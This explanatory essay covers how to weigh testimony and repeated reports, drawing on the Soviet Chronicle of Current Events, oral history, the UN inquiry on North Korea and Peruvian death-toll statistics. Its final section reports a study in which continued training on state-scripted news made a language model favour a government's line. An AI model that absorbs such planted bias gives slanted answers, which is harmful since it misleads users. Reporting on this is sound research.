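*A Chronicle of Current Events* was a typewritten journal of human rights abuses in the Soviet Union. A changing group of anonymous activists produced it in Moscow every two to four months from 1968 to 1982, according to *About* (2026) on A Chronicle of Current Events, the website that hosts the English translation. The same site's *The “Chronicle” in Russian* describes how the journal spread. The editors and their assistants typed a top copy and five carbon copies, then gave each to a trusted person who did the same. If everyone in the chain did this, six copies became 36 at the second typing and 216 at the third.

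News traveled back along the same chain. In A Chronicle of Current Events' *Human Rights Year continues, Dec 1968 (5.6)* (1968), the editors said they could not print a postal address. They asked anyone with information to "tell it to the person from whom you received the Chronicle," who would tell the person before them. Prisoners smuggled reports out of the labor camps, and KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, says that each person who carried them onward knew only the people on either side. An arrested courier could therefore betray at most two people. But an editor with a question for the witness presumably had to send it back through every link.

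The editors mostly collected reports of searches, trials and prison conditions. These contain names, dates and court sentences that somebody can contradict. According to openDemocracy, the editors sometimes held information for weeks or months before publishing it, which would have left time for a second account to arrive.

*Chronicle's reliability & accuracy, '69 (7.14)* (1969), from A Chronicle of Current Events, says that when it was not certain an event had taken place, the Chronicle told readers the item came from rumor. It also warns that retyping introduced mistakes in names, dates and numbers, which multiplied with each new round of copies. A typist can correct a misspelled verb from the context, but not a five-year sentence that has been mistyped as seven.

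When the editors found mistakes, they printed corrections. The contents pages of A Chronicle of Current Events (1975), covering issues 34 to 36, list "Corrections to a List of Prisoners" and "Addenda and Corrigenda." The editors sometimes corrected even minor details. Issue 38 described a colonel who led the police at a dissident's trial, and issue 39 corrected the description.

### What a hostile investigation found

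The defendant at that trial was Sergei Kovalyov, a biologist accused of editing seven issues of the Chronicle. The authorities had arrested him in December 1974 and spent most of a year looking for slander in those issues. This search, by investigators who wanted to find falsehoods, was the closest thing to an audit that the Chronicle received.

A Chronicle of Current Events' *The Trial of Sergei Kovalyov, December 1975 (38.3)* (1975) reports that the physicist Andrei Sakharov, a friend of Kovalyov, gave the results at a press conference. The investigators looked into 172 of the 694 items in the seven issues and accepted 89 as accurate. Of the remaining 83, Kovalyov allowed that 11 might be mistaken and was ready to defend the other 72. Between 52% and about 94% of the investigated items were therefore accurate, depending on whether all 83 were false or only the 11. The investigators probably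 chose items that looked weak, so the other 522 may have been more reliable.

The 89 items are the best evidence here, because investigators building a slander case had no reason to concede them. But we know of the concession through Sakharov, who was on Kovalyov's side. Levy (1975), a Western reporter who stood outside the courtroom, gave a different account in *Trial without jury*. Levy wrote that the 694 reports covered 172 cases, that the prosecution called all of them false, and that Kovalyov admitted to 11 uncorrected errors in the whole set. Levy believed neither side, because nobody could properly investigate Soviet prisons. One point in favor of Sakharov's version is that 89, 72 and 11 add up to 172.

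The court examined only seven items. According to the Chronicle, two witnesses partly refuted certain points. In another item, a prisoner named Yakov Khantsis said that guards had put him in a punishment cell seven times and then in solitary confinement. A prison supervisor answered that the prison had no one-man cells and that nobody could physically endure the punishment cell seven times. The supervisor would very likely have said the same if Khantsis was telling the truth, so his denial is weak evidence. The judge disallowed many of Kovalyov's questions, removed him from the courtroom after a dispute over excluded witnesses, and sentenced him to seven years in a camp and three in exile.

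Sakharov thought the prosecution had cast doubt on at most one or two minor reports. He was partisan, but prosecutors who could pick any seven of 694 items would surely have picked the most damaging errors they could prove.

A note in the English edition of the Chronicle describes its record on accuracy as "remarkable." When two copies of an issue reached the West, they differed only in spelling. But according to the same note, these copies may have come from people close to the editors, before much retyping had taken place. Copies that had been retyped many times might have contained more errors.

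### Authorship, forgery and a narrow circle

Readers didn't know who wrote the Chronicle, but the KGB soon had a good idea. The first issue was dated 30 April 1968, and by 11 June a secret KGB memorandum, *A Chronicle of Current Events* (1968), had named Pavel Litvinov, Natalya Gorbanevskaya and Pyotr Yakir among the people preparing and distributing the journal. Because the editors were anonymous to ordinary readers, none had a public reputation to lose. This changed somewhat in May 1974, when Kovalyov and his colleagues Tatyana Velikanova and Tatyana Khodorovich publicly announced that they would help distribute the journal.

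Anonymous typescripts are also easy to forge. Anyone with a typewriter, including a police agent, could add a false item while copying an issue, and everyone further down that branch would take it as genuine. Comparing copies from different branches would expose the addition, but not a forged document that the editors themselves had accepted, because it would appear in every copy. In 1969 the Chronicle discussed a letter to the Politburo that was circulating under Lenin's name. A Chronicle of Current Events' *The “Chronicle” about itself* reports that readers criticized the commentary and the editors replied in the next issue. Few Soviet readers could have gone to an archive to check whether Lenin wrote the letter.

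The Chronicle's contacts also limited what it could report. Its first reports came from Moscow and Leningrad, and it took years to build up regular sources in places such as Ukraine, Lithuania and Georgia. Even then it mainly covered people the state was punishing for their beliefs, nationality or religion. Workers in a remote town who knew no dissidents had nobody to give their news to, so the lack of a report about an accident at their factory would be weak evidence that none had happened. Underground journals also used one another's material. The charges against Kovalyov included using material from a Lithuanian Catholic journal, so a story that appeared in both that journal and the Chronicle might have had only one source.

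### Vansina's rules for spoken accounts

Spoken testimony depends on memory until someone records it. The historian Jan Vansina faced an extreme version of this problem in Central Africa, where much of the past survived only in what people told their children. He came to think that the poems people had memorized were texts that historians could criticize like any other document.

Vansina (1985), in *Oral Tradition as History*, starts with how a message travels from an event to a written record, and only then applies the rules of textual criticism. In outline, the method asks a historian to do the following:

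1. Reconstruct the chain. Find out who first reported the event, how the account reached the person who told it, and who wrote it down.
2. Separate eyewitnesses from hearsay, and ask what an eyewitness could have seen. A soldier sees only part of a battle, and fear and expectation affect what the soldier notices.
3. Establish what the record is. A poem with fixed wording can preserve old information that a free retelling would lose.
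4. Ask what the account does for the people who keep it. A story about who settled a valley first may support somebody's claim to the land.
5. Compare it with other accounts and with physical or written evidence.

As Vansina emphasizes in *Oral Tradition*, these tests require knowledge of the language and the society. Someone without it may mistake a stock phrase for a factual detail. A language model that has only an English summary of an interview can apply the first and fourth rules to some extent but can do little with the third.

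### The death of Luigi Trastulli

On 17 March 1949, steelworkers in Terni, in central Italy, walked out to protest against the country joining NATO. Police opened fire, and a bullet killed Luigi Trastulli, a 21-year-old steelworker. When the historian Alessandro Portelli interviewed people in Terni about thirty years later, many said Trastulli had died during protests over mass layoffs in 1952 and 1953.

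Portelli (1989) argues in *Historia y memoria* that the mistake about the date is too common and consistent to blame on individual bad memories. When the interviewers pointed out the correct date, the narrators mostly carried on as before. One woman, told that the march had been about peace, asked whether anyone would be killed for joining a peace demonstration.

Her question points to one of Portelli's explanations, which is that a death that mattered so much to the town seemed to need a bigger cause than a routine political march. The workers had also been unable to respond in 1949, which humiliated people who had fought as partisans only a few years earlier. In 1953 they built barricades and fought the police, so moving the death to that year gave it the response they felt it deserved. Third, Communist leaders had since come to describe NATO as an instrument of peace, which made it awkward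 to remember a comrade who had died opposing it.

In their accounts, narrators also changed how Trastulli died. Some said he was machine-gunned as he climbed a wall, a scene Portelli compares to a crucifixion. One said a police van had crushed him. The autopsy found that he died from a bullet fired at close range by an automatic weapon, so at least the story about the van was wrong.

The written sources have errors of their own. The newspaper *Il Messaggero* got Trastulli's first name wrong and reported that a Molotov cocktail had gone off with a bang and a flash. Five days later, the prosecutor wrote that a bottle of flammable liquid had failed to ignite. A second newspaper matched *Il Messaggero* almost phrase for phrase, and Portelli concludes that both had paraphrased a police statement. The Communist paper *L'Unità* called the death of one man a massacre. Most of the court file was spoken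 testimony that policemen and clerks had written down. In court, workers' leaders denied that anyone had organized a demonstration, but one later told Portelli that they had.

Portelli values the inaccurate stories because the misplaced date shows what the killing meant to people in Terni. The stories do not cast doubt on the killing itself, but a historian who had only the interviews could easily have put it in the wrong year and connected it to the wrong protest, however many witnesses agreed. This error appears in a carefully researched book on the steelworks, which drew on workers' accounts and reported one death in the clashes over layoffs. A model that found both the book and the interviews might count the book as written confirmation, even though its author had simply repeated what workers said.

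### The UN inquiry on North Korea

In 2013 the United Nations Human Rights Council set up a commission of inquiry on North Korea. North Korea refused to let the commission in, so it had to rely mainly on people who had left the country. The Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the commission of inquiry* (2014) says that more than 80 witnesses and experts testified in public in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, and that the commission and its staff conducted over 240 confidential interviews. Michael Kirby, a retired Australian judge, chaired the inquiry, and his *Ten Lessons* (2014) includes open methods and public testimony among its lessons. Anyone could watch recordings of the public testimony and judge the witnesses. The commission invited North Korea to question them but got no reply.

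The commission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds," which required a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person reason to believe an event had occurred. This standard is lower than the one prosecutors must meet for a criminal indictment. The law website Just Security compares it with the standard of a UN panel on Sri Lanka, whose findings were meant to trigger further investigation.

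For an individual incident, the commission generally required a credible first-hand source and at least one other credible source that independently supported it. First-hand sources included satellite images, North Korean laws and the government's own public admissions. Commercial satellite images, for example, confirmed the existence of four political prison camps. A second-hand account could count as support only if the witness had heard it directly from someone they knew, "and not as a rumour." When the commission reported something that did not meet these requirements, it identified the source.

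The commission judged the witness separately from the information, because an honest person can be mistaken. Its checklist covered the witness's interests and biases, age and trauma, how long ago the events happened, how the witness knew about them, and why the witness was speaking.

The commission also acknowledged the limits of its evidence. At most 30,000 people had left the country and could have testified. Most came from provinces near the Chinese border, so the commission knew less about the rest of the country. Most witnesses disliked the government. Most potential witnesses were too afraid for their families to speak, even in confidence. Because escape takes time, the commission could not confirm many of the most recent allegations.

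### Shin Dong-hyuk changes his story

Shin Dong-hyuk was the most famous of these witnesses. The journalist Blaine Harden had told his story in *Escape from Camp 14*, a bestseller in 27 languages, according to Asia Society's *Blaine Harden Discusses Retractions by North Korean Prison Camp Survivor Shin Dong-hyuk*. Shin had said that he spent his whole life in Camp 14, a "total control zone" that nobody is meant to leave, until he escaped in 2005.

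In January 2015 Shin admitted that important parts of this were untrue. Harden gives the new version in *Foreword to the World Book Night Edition*. In it, Shin had lived most of his youth in Camp 18, a slightly less brutal prison next door, after the camp boundary moved when he was six or seven. He had escaped twice before 2005 and had reached China once. Guards had tortured him at 21, not 14. He had previously said they cut off part of his finger because he dropped a sewing machine, but now said they smashed the finger while pulling out his fingernails. He also admitted signing a false statement that helped send his mother and brother to their execution.

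A good deal of outside evidence supports the revised story. Shin has scars consistent with extreme torture. A former prison guard recognized them as the work of the political police, though North Korea blames mining accidents and a childhood mishap. North Korea confirmed that it had executed his mother and brother in 1996 and that Shin had escaped to China twice. In a propaganda video, his father denied that they had ever lived in a political prison, but the town he named as Shin's boyhood home was inside a political prison at the time. Kim Hye Sook, who spent 28 years in Camp 18, remembered the execution, although she says guards shot both victims and Shin says they hanged his mother.

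Nobody can confirm Shin's final escape from Camp 14. Some survivors think it was impossible, and another says the man who supposedly escaped with Shin died in a mine accident. Harden thinks it prudent to expect more revisions to Shin's account.

The damage to the UN findings was small. freekorea.us' *Forgive Shin Dong Hyok the man* (2015) quotes Kirby's reply that Shin's testimony took up two paragraphs of a 400-page report. Without those paragraphs, the report still has the satellite images and the other witnesses' testimony. The damage was greater for earlier reports on the camps that had used Shin as a key source, and for any claim about Camp 14 that depended on him alone.

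The case does count against the commission's ability to spot a false account. The commission accepted the testimony it cited as truthful unless it said otherwise, and it accepted Shin's. The truth came out because the North Korean video angered survivors who recognized his father. A false witness with no relative in a propaganda film might never have had to correct his account. Shin confessed to the former guard within days of the video, but both men say they agreed to delay the correction until the UN Security Council had discussed North Korea.

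### What to look for in a text

Consistency is a weaker sign of truth than it seems. Shin told the false version for nearly nine years and rarely changed a detail. He had written it down soon after reaching South Korea, published it in 2007, and often told reporters to read the book. Stevan Weine, a psychiatrist who treats trauma victims, told Harden that a survivor's story is more suspicious when it is coherent. Small contradictions between interviews are therefore a poor reason to dismiss a witness, and a smooth story may only be well rehearsed.

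It helps to find out how the speaker knows each thing. One of Portelli's narrators, Ambrogio Filipponi, gave the exact date the police shot Trastulli, but he was at school at the time. His account of the shooting is therefore second-hand and deserves less weight than his description of the streets afterward. A model can look for phrases such as "I saw" and "we heard" to tell the two kinds of testimony apart, and keep those phrases in its answer.

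Details help most when only an insider would know them and somebody else can check them. Shin's knowledge of the buildings in Camp 14 convinced a human rights group in Seoul that he had been there. The story of the sewing machine was just as vivid, but nobody could check it and it was false. An account may also be vague because details would endanger the witness or their family. The UN commission often withheld exact places and times to protect witnesses.

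Corrections are a good sign if the source volunteered them. The Chronicle's editors looked for their own mistakes and printed them, which suggests that they would have caught others. Shin revised his story after a threat of exposure, so his revision is weaker evidence that the unchallenged parts are accurate.

Payment and other rewards give a witness a reason to exaggerate, particularly the most dramatic parts of a story. The group that published Shin's memoir had also given him housing, an office and two years of therapy, and he later won awards and worldwide attention. But Shin says he changed his story out of shame, and several of the changes hid things he could not bear to admit, so someone who asked only about rewards would have missed that motive.

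People seldom invent a story that could send them to a labor camp, so Kovalyov's willingness to go to prison is good evidence that he believed what the Chronicle printed. It doesn't show that he was right about every item, just as the people in Terni were sincere but got their dates wrong.

A model may also have been trained on only the earlier version of a testimony. *Escape from Camp 14* had been on sale for nearly three years when Shin changed his story, and reviews, interviews and summaries from that time still give the earlier version. If a user asks what happened to Shin, a model with a search tool should look for his later statements before repeating the book's account.

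## Independent witnesses and repeated stories

The UN commission on North Korea had good reason to want independent sources. A second eyewitness adds a good deal of evidence, but someone who only read the first witness's account adds none, however sincerely they repeat it. Five reports can therefore provide as much evidence as five independent witnesses, or only as much as one.

### Five reports or one

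Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that guards shot prisoners at a certain camp one night. Five former prisoners had slept in different huts that night. Assume each would report a shooting with probability 0.6 if it happened and 0.2 if it did not, perhaps after mistaking another noise for gunfire.

A single report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. It turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If all five prisoners report the shooting independently, the combined ratio is 3⁵ = 243 and the odds become 243 to 9, a probability of about 96%. But if four of them are only repeating what the first one said, they would have repeated it whether or not anyone was shot. Each of their reports then has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 25%.

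Readers seldom know which of these situations they are in. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the five reports have a common source. The probability of hearing all five is then an average over the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is:

If the shooting happened: 0.95 × 0.6⁵ + 0.05 × 0.6 ≈ 0.104

If it did not: 0.95 × 0.2⁵ + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0103

The ratio between them is about 10, which gives a probability of about 53%. With a 50% chance of a common source, the same calculation gives 0.339 and 0.100, a ratio of 3.4 and a probability of about 27%.

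Five matching reports are also evidence of copying, and hearing them should raise the reader's suspicion of a common source from 5% to about 61%. If no shooting happened, five independent prisoners would all report one only about 3 times in 10,000, while a single false report that four people copy is quite common. Averaging the final answers using the original 5% suspicion (95% of 96% plus 5% of 25%) gives 93%, which is far too high because it ignores this evidence.

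The table shows the probability of the shooting after different numbers of matching reports.

| Matching reports | No chance of a common source | 5% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 46% | 31% |
| 3 | 75% | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 96% | 53% | 27% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 28% | 25% |

If there is a 5% chance that the reports are copied, belief in the shooting peaks at three matching reports and then falls. Even after a real shooting, each prisoner has a 40% chance of not mentioning it, so ten independent prisoners would be unlikely to all mention it. Copied reports always agree, so copying becomes more likely as the run of matching reports grows.

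These numbers rely on the strong assumptions that either all the reports share a source or none do, and that copying is equally likely whether or not the story is true. If only two of the five prisoners had talked to each other, there would still be four separate reports, enough to reach 90%.

The calculation also assumes that the reader knows how many people could have spoken. If there were twenty prisoners and the other fifteen said nothing about a shooting, each silence would have a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or one half. Together, the fifteen silences would outweigh the five reports and leave the probability of a shooting below 0.1%. But if fear cut the chance that a prisoner would report a shooting to 0.06 when one had happened and 0.02 when none had, the silences would matter little, and five independent reports would still give a probability of about 94%.

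### When everyone agrees

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same rise and fall in police line-ups. They start with a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But they also assume a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for example because the suspect stands out. In a biased line-up, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty. With these figures, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

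Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud that a court had to acquit a defendant it had unanimously condemned to death. The Talmud's own reason, however, is that the court had to put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defense.

A reply on a Columbia University statistics blog, also called *Too good to be true*, calls these conclusions mostly reasonable but exaggerated. It objects to the claim that unanimous witnesses become no more reliable than a random guess as their number grows, and suggests that this result depends on an independence assumption. The model does assume that witnesses in a fair line-up make mistakes independently. The result also depends on how often honest witnesses would disagree. Derek Abbott, who co-wrote the paper, says in *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016) that if the suspect had held the witnesses hostage for a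 month, they could all be expected to identify the same kidnapper.

Abbott's point matters for testimony about large events. If each prisoner would report a real shooting 99% of the time, ten matching reports are no longer surprising. With a 5% chance of a common source, the probability is about 91% after either five or ten reports. Refugees from one starving district should nearly all mention hunger, so their agreement about it is no reason for suspicion, though it would be stranger if forty of them all gave the same death toll.

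### Partly reliable witnesses

Philosophers have studied how agreement between witnesses can make up for their individual unreliability. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins its account of the debate with a 1946 argument by C. I. Lewis. When rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, Lewis argued, "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely." A false witness could have told any of many stories, so two of them would rarely choose the same one.

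Lewis thought each witness needed at least a little initial credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed, arguing in 1985 that enough agreement between independent witnesses could establish a story even if each report was worthless alone. Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence. The reason is that a worthless report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of 1s together still gives 1.

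The usual definition, called conditional independence, requires that once we know whether a shooting happened, one prisoner's report of it gives us no further information about whether another will report it. Independent reports can still agree, since witnesses to a real shooting will all report it because it happened. Five prisoners who never met can fail this test if they all mistook the same truck's backfire for gunfire, and so can people who share a prejudice or a fear. The philosopher Michael Huemer has since proposed other definitions of independence and of worthlessness that avoid Olsson's result, but they are less widely used, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

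*Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, by Bovens and Hartmann, deals with independent, partly reliable sources. In a simple model of this kind, each prisoner has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable prisoner reports a shooting if and only if there was one, and an unreliable prisoner reports one half the time regardless. A prisoner therefore reports a shooting with probability 0.75 if it happened and 0.25 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is again 3, so belief in the shooting rises just as it did before.

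In this model, matching reports also change how much to trust the witness. Because the shooting was unlikely to begin with, the chance that the first prisoner is reliable drops from 50% to 17% after one report. A second matching report raises it to 33%, a third brings it back to 50%, and after five it reaches 64%. The American officials who received Riegner's telegram in August 1942 could reasonably have doubted an informant with such an improbable story. But as first-hand accounts came in that autumn, they should have come to trust both the informant and the story more.

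When witnesses agree, a strange story can end up more credible than an ordinary one. Suppose two witnesses say where a massacre's victims are buried. Each has a 50% chance of knowing the place, and otherwise names one at random. If there are only two equally likely places, one witness makes the named place 75% likely, and a second who agrees raises this to 90%. If there are a hundred equally likely places, one witness makes the named place only about 50% likely, but a second who agrees raises this to 99%, because two witnesses would hardly ever pick the same wrong place by chance. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

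Philosophers disagree about corroboration. Olsson criticized parts of L. Jonathan Cohen's account of it. When Bovens and three colleagues defended Cohen, Olsson accepted some of their improvements to the model but rejected the defense.

In the burial example, the effect disappears if mistaken witnesses tend to give the same answer. If everyone in the district already suspects the old quarry, people who know nothing will name it too. Agreement on an unlikely place rules out coincidence, but one witness may have told the other.

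### Signs of copying

Shared mistakes are the best sign that two texts have a common source. Suppose two accounts of an arrest misspell the victim's name in the same unusual way, an error that a writer working alone would make once in a hundred times. Two writers working separately would both make it once in 10,000 times. If one copied the other, both accounts would contain it about once in a hundred times. The shared misspelling is therefore a hundred times as likely under copying, and would raise a 5% probability of copying to 84%. A correctly spelled name in both accounts is only weak evidence of copying, because careful writers working separately would also spell it correctly.

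Many people can make a common mistake independently, as they did in Terni with the date of Luigi Trastulli's death. But two people are unlikely to arrive independently at a figure as odd as 4,632 dead in Timișoara.

Shared wording, like that of the two newspaper reports of Trastulli's death, is also evidence of copying. But a stock phrase such as "shots rang out" is weak evidence, and translation can hide a source by changing every word. When texts are in different languages, comparing the order of events and what each account leaves out helps to detect copying.

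Dates can show which accounts could be copies of others. If five people first mention a massacre in the week after a foreign radio station reports it, the broadcast may be their source. It may also have made real witnesses willing to speak, so a reader should look for details that were not in the broadcast. Accounts written down in different cities before any broadcast are more likely to be independent, though they could still come from one earlier rumor.

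The most direct method is to trace each citation back until it reaches a person who could have seen the event, or until no earlier source can be found. Medvedev did some of this with *Possev*'s story about Sverdlovsk. A reader should then count original sources rather than publications. A common source does not make a claim false. If ten articles all rest on one doctor's account, together they are as strong as that account, which may be strong evidence.

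It is easier to be confident that two pieces of evidence are independent when they are of different kinds. A satellite photograph of a prison camp cannot be copied from a former prisoner's memoir, although the analyst who labels the buildings may have read the memoir. Repetition can sway a language model, but grouping documents by origin before counting them would avoid the worst cases of treating one repeated story as several independent ones.

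### Estimating deaths that nobody recorded

Statisticians can also use the overlap between separate lists of victims to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them. They call this multiple systems estimation. It is also called capture-recapture because biologists first used it to estimate animal populations, by tagging some animals, releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch had tags.

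Suppose a church lists 400 people killed in a province, a human rights group lists 300, and 100 names are on both lists. The church recorded 100 of the group's 300 victims, or one third. If it also recorded one third of all victims, there were 400 × 3 = 1,200. The two lists together name 400 + 300 − 100 = 600 people, so another 600 would be on neither list.

*How many Peruvians have died?* (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003) derives the general formula. If *A* people are on the first list, *B* on the second and *M* on both, the total is *N* = *AB* ÷ *M*. The formula requires accurate matching between the lists. It assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a victim's chance of being on the other, and that every victim had the same chance of being recorded on a given list.

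Suppose there were really 1,200 deaths, but the two organizations shared some of their information, so 150 names are on both lists. The formula then gives 400 × 300 ÷ 150 = 800, which is 400 too few. If the organizations avoided each other's districts and had only 50 names in common, it gives 2,400, twice the true number. Copying therefore makes the death toll look too small, whereas in the prison camp it made a claim look too certain.

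The lists can also overlap too much when nobody has copied anything. Imagine that 600 of the victims died in towns, where records are good, and 600 in remote villages:

| | Church list | Human rights list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 350 | 240 | 140 | 600 |
| Villages | 50 | 60 | 5 | 600 |
| Both areas together | 400 | 300 | 145 | 828 |

The formula works in each area separately, but applying it to the combined lists misses nearly a third of the deaths because deaths in towns tend to appear on both lists and deaths in villages on neither. Statisticians therefore group similar victims, estimate the deaths in each group, and add up the estimates. With three or more lists, they can also model some of the dependence between the lists.

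The method needs lists of identifiable victims. Five newspapers that each report "about 2,000 dead" give a statistician nothing to match.

### The dispute over Peru

The Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, began an armed struggle against the Peruvian state in 1980, and the conflict lasted until 2000. Ball and colleagues estimated its death toll for the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which had taken 16,886 testimonies. The statisticians matched the victims in those testimonies with those in five other databases, from the public ombudsman, the Red Cross and three human rights organizations. Two teams matched the records separately, allowing for different spellings of Quechua names, and agreed 94% of the time. When a record in the ombudsman's database had come from a human rights group, the statisticians counted it with that group's records to avoid treating one report as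 two.

The researchers identified 24,692 different victims and estimated 69,280 deaths in all, with a 95% confidence interval of 61,007 to 77,552. Earlier figures ranged from 23,000 to 35,000 and did not account for undocumented deaths. As a check, the researchers compared the 1981 and 1993 censuses for Ayacucho, the worst-affected department, and found more people missing than the 26,259 deaths they had estimated there.

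The division of responsibility was harder to estimate. Five of the six databases recorded far more killings by the state than by the Shining Path, and only the commission's own showed the reverse. The five agreed because they had collected similar cases, even if none had copied another, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among five independent sources. Families had mostly gone to the ombudsman and human rights organizations about abuses by the state, and those organizations focused on the state because it had signed human rights agreements.

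About 95% of the documented victims of the Shining Path appeared only in the commission's database, so there was too little overlap to estimate their total directly in most places. Ball and colleagues estimated the victims of the state and the Shining Path together, estimated the state's victims alone, and subtracted. They attributed an estimated 31,331 deaths to the Shining Path and 20,458 to the state.

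In *Capturing correctly*, Rendon (2019) objected to this indirect method and to the study's grouping of victims of unknown perpetrators with those of other killers. Using direct estimates, Rendon put the death toll at 48,000 and found that the state had killed more people than the Shining Path. Rendon's 2012 estimate had been much lower, at 28,000 dead and missing, according to Global Voices (2012).

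Two of the original analysts, Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, replied with data from a later government survey that had recorded many more Shining Path victims. *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), summarizes their case. After assigning likely perpetrators to unattributed deaths, Manrique-Vallier and Ball counted 19,636 documented Shining Path victims, more than the 18,341 Rendon had estimated in total, including undocumented victims. They also argued that Rendon had extrapolated from unrepresentative places. A direct estimate requires overlap between lists, but more overlap lowers the estimate of missing deaths, so choosing places with enough overlap could make the total too low.

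HRDAG also uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many deaths both missed. Of the 19,636 victims, 6,294 appeared only in the 2003 data, 9,002 only in the new survey, and 4,340 in both. If the lists were independent, the number of deaths missing from both would be 6,294 × 9,002 ÷ 4,340, or about 13,055, for a total of 32,691. HRDAG warns that the lists were not independent and uses this figure only to show the rough scale.

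In a reply, Rendon pointed out that the count before that adjustment, 17,687, was within the direct method's margin of error and much closer to 18,341 than to the original 31,331. Rendon also found that the indirect method predicted negative numbers of killings in 26 of the areas the analysts had divided the country into, and called on them to retract their estimates.

The reply seems stronger on the number of Shining Path victims. A count of documented victims is a minimum, so an estimate of the total is no better for being close to it. The 2003 data contained only about a third of the Shining Path victims in the new survey, which makes it hard to believe that the two sources together had found nearly everyone. Missed matches between names could explain part of the gap, but HRDAG calculates that Rendon's lowest estimate would need 63% more matches than the researchers found. Rendon's criticism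 of the indirect method is more convincing, because a method that predicts a negative number of deaths fits the data badly.

Three of the original analysts, Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, have since replaced that method. Their 2019 paper, *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, directly estimates deaths caused by the Shining Path using all seven databases. They acknowledge that many of the 2003 study's solutions relied on untestable assumptions.

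| | Total deaths | Shining Path | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues, 2003 | 69,280 | 31,331 | 20,458 |
| Rendon, 2019 | 48,000 | 18,341 | More than the Shining Path |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, cautious assumptions | 58,234 | 33,736 | 22,331 |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, looser assumptions | 65,958 | 34,267 | 29,391 |

The last two rows use the same data but different prior assumptions about how likely each list was to include a victim, and this alone changes the total by nearly 8,000. When the researchers did not divide the country into regions, they got 80,562. To avoid choosing regions that produced a convenient answer, two of them ran the calculations and hid the results from the third, who drew the finer boundaries.

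Manrique-Vallier and colleagues prefer the lower of their two estimates. Under its assumptions, the Shining Path almost certainly killed more people than the state did, while under the looser assumptions of the higher estimate, the probability is about 90%. Other statisticians reanalyzed the Peruvian data in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) and still described the total and who was most responsible as matters of ongoing debate.

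## How language models weigh sources now

The statisticians in Peru knew which organization had supplied each record, so they could identify duplicates and count each victim once. A language model usually has no information about who supplied each account in its training text. Its answer about a hidden event depends on that text and on how it weighs the sources it reads after training. Several groups of researchers tested both in 2026.

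### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six linked studies. Five concern China, where the researchers could identify much of the text that the state had written or selected. They had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas through approved news.

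In the first study, they searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training set with about 189 million Chinese web pages. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough runs of words with a state article that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third text. About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number that come from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Pages about soccer and the weather matched about as often as the average page, but the rate was between 3% and 24% for pages that named political leaders and institutions.

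Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official websites to remove state media would miss most of it.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for signs of memorization. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it supplied the rest. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The models had probably seen state media in training, but the test doesn't show that this changed their answers.

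The third study tested that directly. The researchers continued training Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

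Of the six studies, only this one changed the training text and measured the result, so it is the only direct evidence that state media causes more favorable answers. It may overstate the effect in ordinary training because, as Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges, recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones.

The fourth and fifth studies put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the question in Chinese more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, they chose it about half the time. When a language model did the judging, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet's answers, 84.0% for GPT-4o's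 and 88.2% for Claude Opus's. Questions from real users produced the same pattern.

The researchers changed only the language, so the language must have caused the difference. But state media may not be the whole reason. Chinese writers with no connection to the state may also describe China more favorably than English-language writers do, and even the random web pages in the third study had some effect.

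The sixth study compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press was, the more models' answers in its language favored its government compared with their answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press also differ in many other ways, including how much people there write online.

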